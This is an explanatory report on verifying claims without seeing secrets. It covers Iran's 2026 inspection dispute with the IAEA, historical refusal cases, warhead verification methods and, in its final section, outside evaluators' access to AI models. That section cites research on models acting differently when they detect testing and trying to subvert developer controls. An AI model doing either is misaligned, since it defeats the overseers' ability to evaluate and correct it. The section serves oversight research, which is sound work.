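### Are the sites too dangerous to enter?

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that the strikes had made it "materially impossible" to grant safe access. A bombed enrichment plant is dangerous. It may contain unstable concrete, live munitions and leaked uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moist air to form a highly toxic acid. Inspectors also can't check a hall buried under rubble.

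According to the four Western governments, the agency has repeatedly said that no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevents access. The agency hasn't been inside, so it can't know the condition of every room, but Iran's word alone doesn't settle the question either. The two sides could first send engineers to inspect the entrances. Traffic at the Isfahan tunnels suggests that people could at least reach the entrances there.

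Danger also doesn't explain why Iran has sent no paperwork. Its safeguards agreement requires a special report without delay after an unusual event that may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and Iran can write one in an office. In *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(f) イランの保障措置協定)ステートメント*, Japan's ambassador, 海部 (2025), acknowledged the difficulties at the bombed facilities but still urged Iran to submit the report. The agency even offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Damage at Fordow can't justify closing the Tehran research reactor to inspectors, because the June 2025 strikes didn't damage the reactor and inspectors had visited it again in the autumn.

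### May Iran wait until the threats end?

According to the IAEA, Grossi wrote to Iran on 3 February 2026 that the country couldn't make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". The word "perceived" looks like a poor choice, since the United States and Israel attacked again 25 days later. Grossi has said throughout that Iran can't suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

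The agency also admits that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation". Ordinary inspection plans are designed for intact storage halls with last year's seals still on the doors, so after an air strike the two sides need new procedures. The agency has offered to negotiate them. The model agreement's clause on "unusual circumstances" likewise calls for the state to help find another way to inspect. Iran has instead treated the attacks as a reason to delay these arrangements.

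Iran's conditions have also expanded beyond safety. In February it said that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation. In November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors wouldn't reach the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's demands had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Two weeks later Eslami asked for the condemnation. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran also wants war reparations, the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade before it will negotiate with the United States over its nuclear programme. These may be fair demands to make of an attacker, but the release of frozen assets has no bearing on whether inspectors can count cylinders safely.

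Najafi answers that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). He is right that the interruption began with the attacks rather than with Iran expelling the IAEA, and one of the states now demanding access bombed the sites. But the agency owes its duty to check the uranium to all the treaty's members, and most of them took no part in the bombing.

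### Does international law excuse a refusal?

Iran has called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", wording that resembles that of several recognised legal defences. None of these defences seems to cover everything Iran has withheld.

One possible legal defense is force majeure. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is excused if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform a duty. A collapsed tunnel could qualify until someone clears it. The defense doesn't apply if a visit has only become harder or riskier, and it doesn't excuse a state from writing a report.

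Under a related rule in the law of treaties, a state may end a treaty if something indispensable to carrying it out is permanently lost. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. Iran would have difficulty using this rule because the indispensable thing here is the uranium, which it doesn't claim to have lost.

Iran could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. It would argue that it accepted inspections in 1974 on the assumption that nobody would bomb the inspected plants. This defence works only if the assumption was an essential basis of the state's consent and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The bombing has made Iran's duties more dangerous, but Iran still has to account for its uranium and let inspectors check. The International Court of Justice rejected both of these treaty defences in 1997, when Hungary used them to justify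 abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia.

Self-defence probably suits Iran's case better. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed that a state lawfully defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with that defence. The proposal isn't binding, but it closely matches Iran's complaint. Iran could use it to withhold the location of its uranium from the Board while attacks continue. But Iran would struggle to explain why telling the agency the quantity would weaken its defences, or why it must keep inspectors out of an undamaged research reactor.

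Iran could still end the safeguards agreement by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some Iranian politicians want it to leave, but Grossi has called leaving unwise. Iran says it hasn't abandoned its treaty obligations, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

### Inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA has worked in a war zone in Ukraine. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022. IAEA staff crossed the front line that September and then stayed in rotating teams, despite shelling and drone attacks nearby. They mainly monitor safety, but inspectors have also checked the plant's nuclear material.

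The Russian occupiers of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant have restricted the IAEA team's access. They kept the team off reactor roofs for months in 2023, when Ukraine feared that Russia had placed explosives there, and have repeatedly limited access to the turbine halls. These limits slowed the team's work and left specific questions unanswered, but the agency could still see most of the plant and report which rooms it hadn't entered.

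Zaporizhzhia shows that a war doesn't by itself make inspection impossible, but it is a poor guide to the risk that inspections help an enemy choose targets. The fuel there is in known reactors and pools, and no air force is looking for it. Ukraine also wants the inspectors there, whereas Iran suspects that they will help the enemy.

### A return by gradual steps

In a briefing to the Security Council on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran to take gradual technical steps that would allow inspectors to return. He said that revisiting the Cairo arrangement could help with the practical problems at the bombed sites, and that the agency was ready to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns. But he maintained that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

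The steps could begin with the undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, where Iran already admitted inspectors after the first war. Iran could then submit its report on the bombed plants, but let the details of the most sensitive locations be read only in Tehran. Engineers from both sides could then check which entrances are safe. Inspectors would measure and seal the uranium enriched to 60% last. Iran would reveal a little more at each stage, and could see whether the information leaked before moving on.

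This order has a serious drawback for the agency, which would have to wait longest to check the material that matters most. A small amount of 60% uranium is enough for a bomb, and a year of successful visits to research reactors would give inspectors no information about it. The agency would therefore need a date for the final step, even if the earlier steps went slowly.

Iran has no guarantee that the bombing won't resume during inspections. In its letter of 3 November, it said that Trump's continuing threats to attack its nuclear facilities had undermined the conditions for safe and effective safeguards. Only the United States and Israel can remove that threat. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four Western powers told the Board it was up to Iran to seize the opportunity for inspectors to return. The United States would give up little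 by publicly promising not to strike any site while inspectors are working there, and the promise would test whether Iran's objection is really about safety.

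## Is a refusal evidence that something is being hidden?

A state's refusal to admit inspectors should raise suspicion at least a little, because a state with a secret bomb workshop has a stronger motive to refuse than a state without one. But a refusal does not prove guilt, because nearly every government has something to hide. A state with no nuclear secrets may still refuse inspections in order to protect its missile plans or its leader's living quarters.

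### The inference in numbers

How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends mainly on how often innocent states refuse, where "innocent" means only that a state has no hidden weapons effort. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Imagine 1,000 states, of which 100 (10%) are hiding a weapons effort. Inspectors ask all of them for access, and 90 of the 100 refuse. If 10% of the 900 innocent states also refuse, that adds another 90 refusals. The chance that a state which refuses is hiding something is then

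90 / (90 + 90) = 50%.

If 70% of the innocent states refuse, they add 630 refusals, and the chance is only

90 / (90 + 630) = 12.5%.

In the second case, inspectors learn almost nothing from a refusal, because they would have estimated 10% without it. Even if all 100 guilty states refused, their estimate would rise only to 13.7%.

Inspectors generally ask for unusual access because they already have reason for suspicion. If they put the chance of hidden work at 50% before asking, a refusal raises it to 90% if few innocent states would refuse, but only to about 56% if most would.

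Managed access makes a refusal stronger evidence that a state is hiding something. If inspectors let a state cover its missiles and lock up its drawings, and ask only to take a dust sample from a shelf, protecting the missiles is no longer much of a reason to refuse. If this offer cuts the share of innocent states that refuse from 70% to 10%, the chance that a refusing state is hiding something rises from 12.5% to 50%. The IAEA therefore has good reason to make a generous offer even when it expects a government to refuse. But the offer has this effect only if it protects the secret and the host believes that the inspectors will keep to the terms.

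### North Korea's waste sites

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992. It declared that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all in a single campaign. The inspectors' samples suggested several campaigns, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. Analysing the leftover waste would help determine how much. American satellite images showed two structures near the extraction plant that looked like waste stores. A former IAEA official recalled in an interview with PNNL that the Board saw pictures of the waste area before and after someone had covered it with earth, grass and trees.

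*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the dispute that followed. In September 1992 North Korea allowed brief visits to two places the agency suspected. One was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, officials saw a one-storey building under military control, and the agency later received information that it also had an underground level. The agency asked to return and take samples there, and added a second suspected waste site to its request.

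North Korea objected that the building was on a military site unrelated to its nuclear activities. The agency replied that it only wanted to know what the space under the floor was for. To make access easier, it had proposed an informal visit, which it considered "less dramatic than a special inspection" (IAEA). In February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection. In March the Director General, Hans Blix, also offered to discuss arrangements to minimise North Korea's security concerns, as long as inspectors could do their work, including taking samples. This offer resembled the managed access that the Additional Protocol provided for four years later.

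By then North Korea had given several other reasons. In January it complained that the agency was using information from a third party. On 10 March it cited the "state of semi-war" it had declared over a joint American and South Korean military exercise. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty two days later, and on 16 March it accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile plot. The exercise may have been a real worry, but it can't explain a refusal that began months earlier.

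On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency couldn't verify that no material had been diverted. Neither finding required the Board to decide whether North Korea was hiding plutonium.

Inspectors never got into the two sites, so the amount of plutonium remains uncertain. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but by then it had access to much more spent fuel, so the test doesn't show how much plutonium it had in 1992. The best evidence of concealment is still the samples, which inspectors took before the dispute over the waste sites began, so the refusal added to a suspicion that was already well founded.

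### Syria's bombed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel said it was a reactor built with North Korean help, according to Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad*. Syria denied this, saying the building was military and had no nuclear purpose. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008, after clearing away the ruins. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. Syria then refused further visits there and access to other sites the IAEA thought were connected, again saying they were military.

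Syria had no additional protocol in force, so the agency couldn't use the protocol's rules on managed access. The agency could have requested a special inspection but never did, and the inquiry stalled for years.

President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA that it had found nuclear material and invited inspectors to examine it (UNN, *The IAEA gained access to undeclared nuclear sites in Syria*, 2026). That August the agency visited Dair Alzour for the first time since 2008 (Fayez and Dincel, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*, 2026). Its inspectors saw cooling equipment there consistent with a reactor. At another site, which Syria had disclosed only that July, they found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in finished fuel rods (Soha, *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí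 mật*, 2026).

The IAEA concluded that Assad's government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel factory and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The new government benefits from exposing its predecessor, but it could hardly have faked 73 tonnes of uranium. People who read Syria's refusals as a sign of concealment were therefore right, although it took 18 years and a change of government to confirm this. Soha reports that the reactor was designed to make plutonium and had no turbine to generate electricity, but that it is still unclear whether Syria sought nuclear weapons.

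### Iraq's presidential sites

Iraq kept UN inspectors out of eight presidential compounds, citing national sovereignty, the Minnesota Daily reported in 1998. That February, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and negotiated special terms. Iraq promised unrestricted access, and the UN commission UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "national security, sovereignty and dignity".

The detailed rules are in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). At least two senior diplomats would accompany each team as observers. Inspectors would choose the date and time. They would have to consider an Iraqi official's objection to their entering a particular building, but the objection couldn't stop their work.

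About 70 inspectors and 20 diplomats visited the compounds between 26 March and 2 April. They looked briefly into roughly 1,000 buildings, according to the report attached to Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). Iraq raised security objections to aerial photographs, satellite positioning devices, detailed sketches of buildings and searches of computers. It dropped most of these objections after arguments on the spot, and its officials were often ready to break down doors, even steel ones, when keys were missing. It blocked all but one of the helicopter landings inside the compounds, partly on grounds of dignity.

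The inspectors found nothing forbidden, but this proved little. Charles Duelfer, the UNSCOM deputy head who led the experts, stressed that they hadn't come to search. Iraq had had more than a month to prepare, and most of the buildings were empty. Iraq said it had emptied them because it expected an attack. This was believable, since the United States and Britain did bomb Iraq that December, but a government hiding weapons would have emptied them too.

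Iraq's concern about security was also reasonable, since the United States was using UNSCOM's work in those years to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons in March 2003 and wasn't trying to restart its nuclear programme (RFE/RL). His finding doesn't show what the compounds had held before Iraq emptied them. Iraq had also hidden banned work earlier, and had continued research on biological weapons until 1996, according to the Arms Control Association.

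A secret 2006 CIA paper, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and published, reviewed why the agency had misread Iraq. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared items along with the evidence, so it couldn't later prove that they were gone. Time quotes the review's finding that "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness seemed to confirm that Iraq was hiding evidence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, analysts had thought too little about what else a "paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect. In the illustration's terms, they had badly underestimated how often an innocent Iraq would refuse. Saddam Hussein also had a motive to hide that he had no weapons. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American retaliation for keeping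 inspectors out.

George Tenet, then head of the CIA, defended the agency's pre-war judgement in a speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute. He pointed out that Iraq had lied repeatedly about its weapons and couldn't account for all of them. That record justified strong initial suspicion. But analysts shouldn't have treated every new obstruction as further proof that Iraq had weapons, because a government that obstructs inspectors whether or not it has weapons reveals little by doing so.

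### South Africa's open doors

South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It raised no security objection and asked for no special terms. Rosenthal and colleagues report that inspectors could go anywhere they considered necessary and take environmental samples.

South Africa didn't mention its nuclear weapons in its first report to the IAEA. It arguably had no duty to, provided that it had no weapons or undeclared material left. Inspectors became suspicious of a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs, and of an abandoned nuclear laboratory just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research site. The agency pressed South Africa to explain both sites and some discrepancies in its uranium accounts. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had made six bombs and taken them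 apart, and it let inspectors interview the people who had worked on them. The agency found no sign that the declared stock of nuclear material was incomplete.

South Africa shows that a government can give inspectors full access and still not tell them the most important fact, in this case that it had built nuclear weapons. Access mattered because inspectors used it to find inconsistencies. Openness was also easier for South Africa than for the other three, since it had already given up the weapons it would have needed to hide.

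### Telling protection from pretext

The most useful sign of good faith is an offer to answer the inspectors' question in another way, because a host that is hiding the answer has to reject every method that would work. A host that is protecting something else should usually welcome such an alternative. North Korea could have had its own staff collect waste samples while inspectors watched, as Iran later did at Parchin, but it offered only further talks and explanations.

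A restriction should also be no wider than the secret requires. North Korea's military objection didn't justify refusing a waste sample from a basement, because the sample would reveal very little about its army. Iraq's special terms applied only to eight named compounds, and the usual procedures continued everywhere else. Inside the compounds, Iraq's objection to positioning devices made sense because the government expected air strikes, but its reluctance to let inspectors examine computers could have protected almost anything.

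An honest restriction should normally end on a set date or when the reason for it ends. North Korea said it would stay out of the treaty until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA became impartial, but North Korea itself would have judged whether those conditions were met. Iraq wanted an end date for the inspections themselves. It refused to sign a rule requiring 24 hours' notice of changes to a compound's boundaries, because the rule would have implied that inspectors could keep coming back. A time limit on inspections is a warning sign, since a host can wait until the visits stop.

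Consistency is harder to judge, because a government under attack can have reasons to refuse that it didn't have a month before. Suspicion is justified when the new reason can't explain the earlier refusal, as with North Korea's "semi-war", or when the government's demands no longer have anything to do with the secret it says it is protecting, as with some of Iran's conditions in 2026.

Cleaning up a site is a less reliable sign, though it looks damning. Syria cleared away a real reactor, whereas Iraq emptied its palaces and secretly destroyed weapons it was supposed to give up. All these signs become less useful once governments know what inspectors look for. A guilty state can easily write a narrow objection with an end date, but faking an alternative test that answers the question is much harder.

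Four cases are a very weak test of any of this. They are famous because they turned into crises or ended in a disclosure. South Africa didn't refuse at all, and North Korea's waste sites remain unexamined. The signs also come partly from these cases, so we should expect them to fit. The cases also can't show how often innocent states refuse, which matters most in the calculation. Many refusals probably end in a quiet compromise, as Brazil's did over its centrifuges, and nobody learns for certain whether the state was hiding anything. A fair test would use the IAEA's records of every visit that a state refused or delayed, with someone judging each objection before learning how it ended, but the agency keeps most of those records confidential.

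## Can inspectors verify a claim without seeing the secret?

Managed access lets a host cover a missile while an inspector takes a wipe sample from a shelf, but it doesn't help when the inspector has to check the secret object itself. Suppose Russia declares that a sealed canister holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. Ordinary safeguards instruments could confirm this, but their readings would reveal the plutonium's exact mass and isotopic makeup, which Russia keeps secret. Sharing this information could also break Russia's treaty promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

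One solution is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that lets an instrument measure everything but shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material was still in classified forms.

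The three parties expected that trying to confirm each item was a warhead of a particular model would raise far greater security concerns, so they decided to accept classified items without establishing that they came from warheads. They planned to check enough items to notice if about 1% of the monitored stock went missing.

The working group looked for an instrument that couldn't pick up anything classified, and found none. It therefore chose standard safeguards instruments behind a barrier, which would answer three questions about each item:

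- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is there less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in American and Russian weapons?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

A gamma-ray detector identifies the isotopes from the energies of their radiation. To estimate the mass, the system counts neutrons that arrive close together, because a splitting nucleus releases several at once.

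The threshold hides the exact plutonium mass but also limits inspectors' ability to detect removals. If it is 2 kg of plutonium, an item with 2.1 kg and one with 4 kg both pass, so a host could remove almost half the plutonium from the larger item unnoticed. A threshold closer to the true mass would let inspectors detect more cheating but would also reveal more about the weapon. The parties planned to set a separate threshold for each facility.

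After passing the test, the items would go under seal to a plant that would turn them into unclassified material. Inspectors would monitor the plant's perimeter, use ordinary methods to measure everything that came out, and enter once a year under managed access to check that no warhead parts were piling up inside.

### How the barrier works

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. Metal shielding stops radio signals from entering or leaving. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements stay in memory that loses its contents without power. If someone opens the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data.

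The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see the full readings from an unclassified item and compare them with the item's known properties to check that the system measures correctly. This check is useful only if the system behaves the same way in secure mode, so the designers kept the measuring computer from receiving any signal about which mode was on. A rigged program could still react to something in the item itself, such as a small radioactive source the host had added as a trigger.

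American experts built two prototypes. They showed the first at Los Alamos in June 1999, and the second, which measured six attributes, followed a year later. According to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, the Americans used a barrier system on a classified plutonium item in front of a Russian delegation. Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes because the barrier hid the diagnostic information from them too.

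A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built the final system, the AVNG, with American money (its history is summarised in Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes a three-day trial there in June 2009. The AVNG correctly classified plutonium sources of 1 kg and 3.5 kg, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the operators opened a door during secure mode, the system shut down as designed.

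Only one of the plutonium measurements took place in secure mode. The source weighed 1 kg and had too much plutonium-240, so it correctly failed both the mass and isotope tests. The AVNG therefore never passed an item in secure mode during the trial, and a pass is the result an inspector would rely on.

### Why nobody put it into use

By November 2001 Russia and the United States had nearly agreed on a model treaty text and had essentially settled the first arrangements for one storage site in each country. But the new Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project, and a separate American-Russian plutonium agreement had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the parties declared the work complete. Shea later wrote that the new administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The parties left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither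 did.

The project's final report was too optimistic in finding "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. At a seminar described in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), Shea said the project had not settled how one party could check the equipment without making the others trust the equipment less.

### Who can trust the box?

The host and the inspector each fear tampering by the other. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that an inspector could steal secret data, while the host could make a harmless object look like a warhead.

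Neither side can solve this by supplying the box itself. If the inspector brings it, the host will want to take it apart to look for a hidden transmitter, and the inspector then can't be sure what the host changed. If the host supplies it, the inspector has the same doubt from the start. The inspector also can't take the box home afterwards, because the host will worry that some secret is still in its memory.

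Designing the box together helps because both sides know what should be inside. At Sarov, the American observers had followed the AVNG's development for years and recognised its parts. But the machine was in a secure area, so they had to sit in a conference room each afternoon and watch a video of that morning's tests. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the observers checked that the video was genuine. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave, and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear on the recording.

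Random choice can protect the hardware in a similar way. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, she has a 10% chance of using it and a 90% chance of dismantling it. If the host has rigged more than one, she is certain to dismantle at least one of them. This works only if her experts can recognise the tampering and the host can't alter the chosen box afterwards.

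### What Britain and Norway learned

Britain and Norway began testing these ideas together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise in Norway in June 2009. To avoid spreading weapon secrets, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the weapon state "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb, and British experts played inspectors from "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

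The two countries had designed a barrier jointly, and each built one from ordinary commercial parts. Each device showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red light if it didn't. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one it had removed. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. This exception is a weakness, because a host that wanted to fake a result would probably tamper with that module.

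The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They were highly confident that they had followed the same object through the whole process, but they couldn't confirm that it had been a bomb in the first place. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". The host also supplied the equipment, and the inspectors only pretended to authenticate it during the exercise.

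Simple precautions had mixed results. The inspectors put glitter glue on the host's seals and photographed the random pattern, so that they could detect a replaced seal by comparing patterns. The comparison worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors also sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which gave them chances to take measurements unsupervised.

In December 2010 Britain played the host at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, with orders to put security first. Its team withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the Norwegian inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the seals and detector would work, or whether the host could fool the detector. They left without a suitable inspection plan. A barrier can protect the reading,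 but inspectors need to know enough about the room and the container to trust that reading.

The engineers later tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. In 2015 the two governments still described it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

### A comparison that produces a blank

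An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector wants to know whether a test item is identical to a reference warhead that she already trusts. Behind each item stands a row of detectors filled with tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics to hack. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure, which in simplified form goes like this:

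1. The two sides agree on a number, N-max. It is the bubble count a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. The host works out in private how many bubbles each detector will gain when a genuine warhead is in the beam. It then exposes the detector to enough neutrons to supply the rest of N-max in advance.
3. The inspector chooses at random which preloaded set goes behind the reference and which behind the test item.
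4. The host turns on the neutron source, both sides monitor its output, and they count the bubbles.

Suppose N-max is 1,000. Only 300 bubbles will form behind a dense part of the warhead, so the host preloads that detector with 700. About 800 will form behind a thin part, so the host preloads that one with 200. Both detectors then show about 1,000 bubbles, as if there had been no warhead in the beam. If the host has replaced the dense part with something that lets through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles, the detector behind it shows about 1,150. Random variation is only about √1,000, or 32 bubbles, so the difference of 150 is easy to detect.

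The random variation mustn't reveal the secret either. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles, the total would vary only as much as the 300 added during the test, by about √300, or 17. An inspector who repeated the test many times could measure that variation and calculate the 300 from it. But the preloaded bubbles also come from neutrons, and their number varies randomly too, so the total varies by about √1,000, or 32, however the 1,000 bubbles are divided between the preload and the test.

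A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to match a fake warhead. But it doesn't know which set the inspector will put behind the fake, and with one reference and one test item it guesses wrong half the time. If the inspector detects every mismatch, the host's chance of cheating for five rounds without being caught is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

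With more items, the host's best strategy is to make all of them fake except the reference. If there are ten items and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes a single round with a probability of

1/10 + (9/10 × 0.1) = 0.19.

A mismatch also reveals something about the design, because the detectors then show the difference between the preload and the object. This should deter cheating, but an honest host that mixes up two sets could also give away part of its secret. The host also has to control what the inspector measures. Philippe and colleagues assume that she sees only the bubble counts and can't test the detectors for radioactivity left by the neutrons.

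### Tests with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures, for an N-max of 1,191. When the test pattern matched the reference, the counts varied around N-max about as much as expected by chance.

They then tried four fakes. The test clearly detected a pattern with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The result was less clear for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so whether the fake failed would depend on the standard the two sides had agreed. Repeating the test would help distinguish the fake from a genuine item.

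The detectors differed in sensitivity by 3.7%, or about 44 bubbles, more than the random variation of about 35, so the researchers had to correct for the difference. They also tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material. The experiment therefore supports the principle but doesn't show that the method would catch a well-made fake warhead.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports another physical test, this one using slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host puts a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object. If the combined effect is the same for the reference and the test item, the two match. The inspector also learns an upper limit on what the object contains, but the researchers calculate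 that a filter with 1–2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium would make this limit too loose to be useful.

### The first warhead

Both methods show only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass. The attribute test doesn't need a reference warhead, but it can't distinguish a warhead from any other large enough piece of weapons-grade plutonium. That was acceptable for the Trilateral Initiative, whose only aim was to take plutonium out of military use. It isn't enough for a treaty based on warhead counts, because a host could hand over spare plutonium and keep the warhead.

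Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose the reference warhead from those on active missiles or bombers. A state is unlikely to arm its forces with dummies, especially if it can't predict which weapon the inspectors will pick. The reference then has to stay under reliable seal between inspections, possibly for years. The host can reduce handling of the reference by preparing its preloads with other warheads of the same type.

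Better records could help inspectors track weapons they have already accepted as genuine. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system in which a state could prove that its warhead records comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive details. So far the system exists only as software and a simulation. It could help expose inconsistent records, but inspectors would still have to check that the object in the container is the one in the record.

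## Why do AI developers limit what outside evaluators can see?

Outside evaluators usually test an AI model through a connection that the developer controls, so the developer decides what they can see, whereas a warhead inspector's detector is at least in front of the secret object. Much outside testing of AI models isn't required by law, so evaluators have to negotiate for what they want to see.

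### What an outsider could get

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access adds all of them and the ability to retrain the model. Access also includes information about the model and time to test it.

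| What the evaluator gets | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| Chat access | How the finished product behaves, including what it refuses to do |
| A version that doesn't refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| The model's hidden reasoning (its "chain of thought") | Whether a poor result reflects a lack of skill or something else, such as a refusal |
| Probabilities and internal signals | How likely a dangerous answer is, even if it never appears in the test |
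| Fine-tuning (extra training) | Whether a little more training brings out hidden skills or removes safeguards |
| The weights | All of the above, with her own tools and nobody watching |
| Training data and methods | What behaviour the developer rewarded, and whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Internal logs | What the model has done inside the company, and whether the company's monitors noticed |

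*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access (2024) is the least an audit needs. It also has advantages, since evaluators can repeat a question as often as they like and don't need to understand how the model works inside. But it is a slow way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. The chance that an evaluator asks 1,000 times and never sees it is

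(999/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

She would need about 3,000 tries to reduce that to 5%. With grey-box access, she can read the probability of a particular answer directly, though only for wordings she has thought of.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can examine a model's internals and fine-tune it will find problems they would miss by only questioning it. It argues that auditors also need documents and data from the developer.

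By 2026 evaluators were asking for access to the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its public release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. And a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

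The weights are therefore the most dangerous thing to hand over, but not the most informative for every question. Apollo, a British group that studies whether models deceive their developers, wants companies to be able to show four things, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out:

- Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
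- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights could test the second claim herself, but she would need the company's records to settle the first or the third.

### What developers gave in 2025 and 2026

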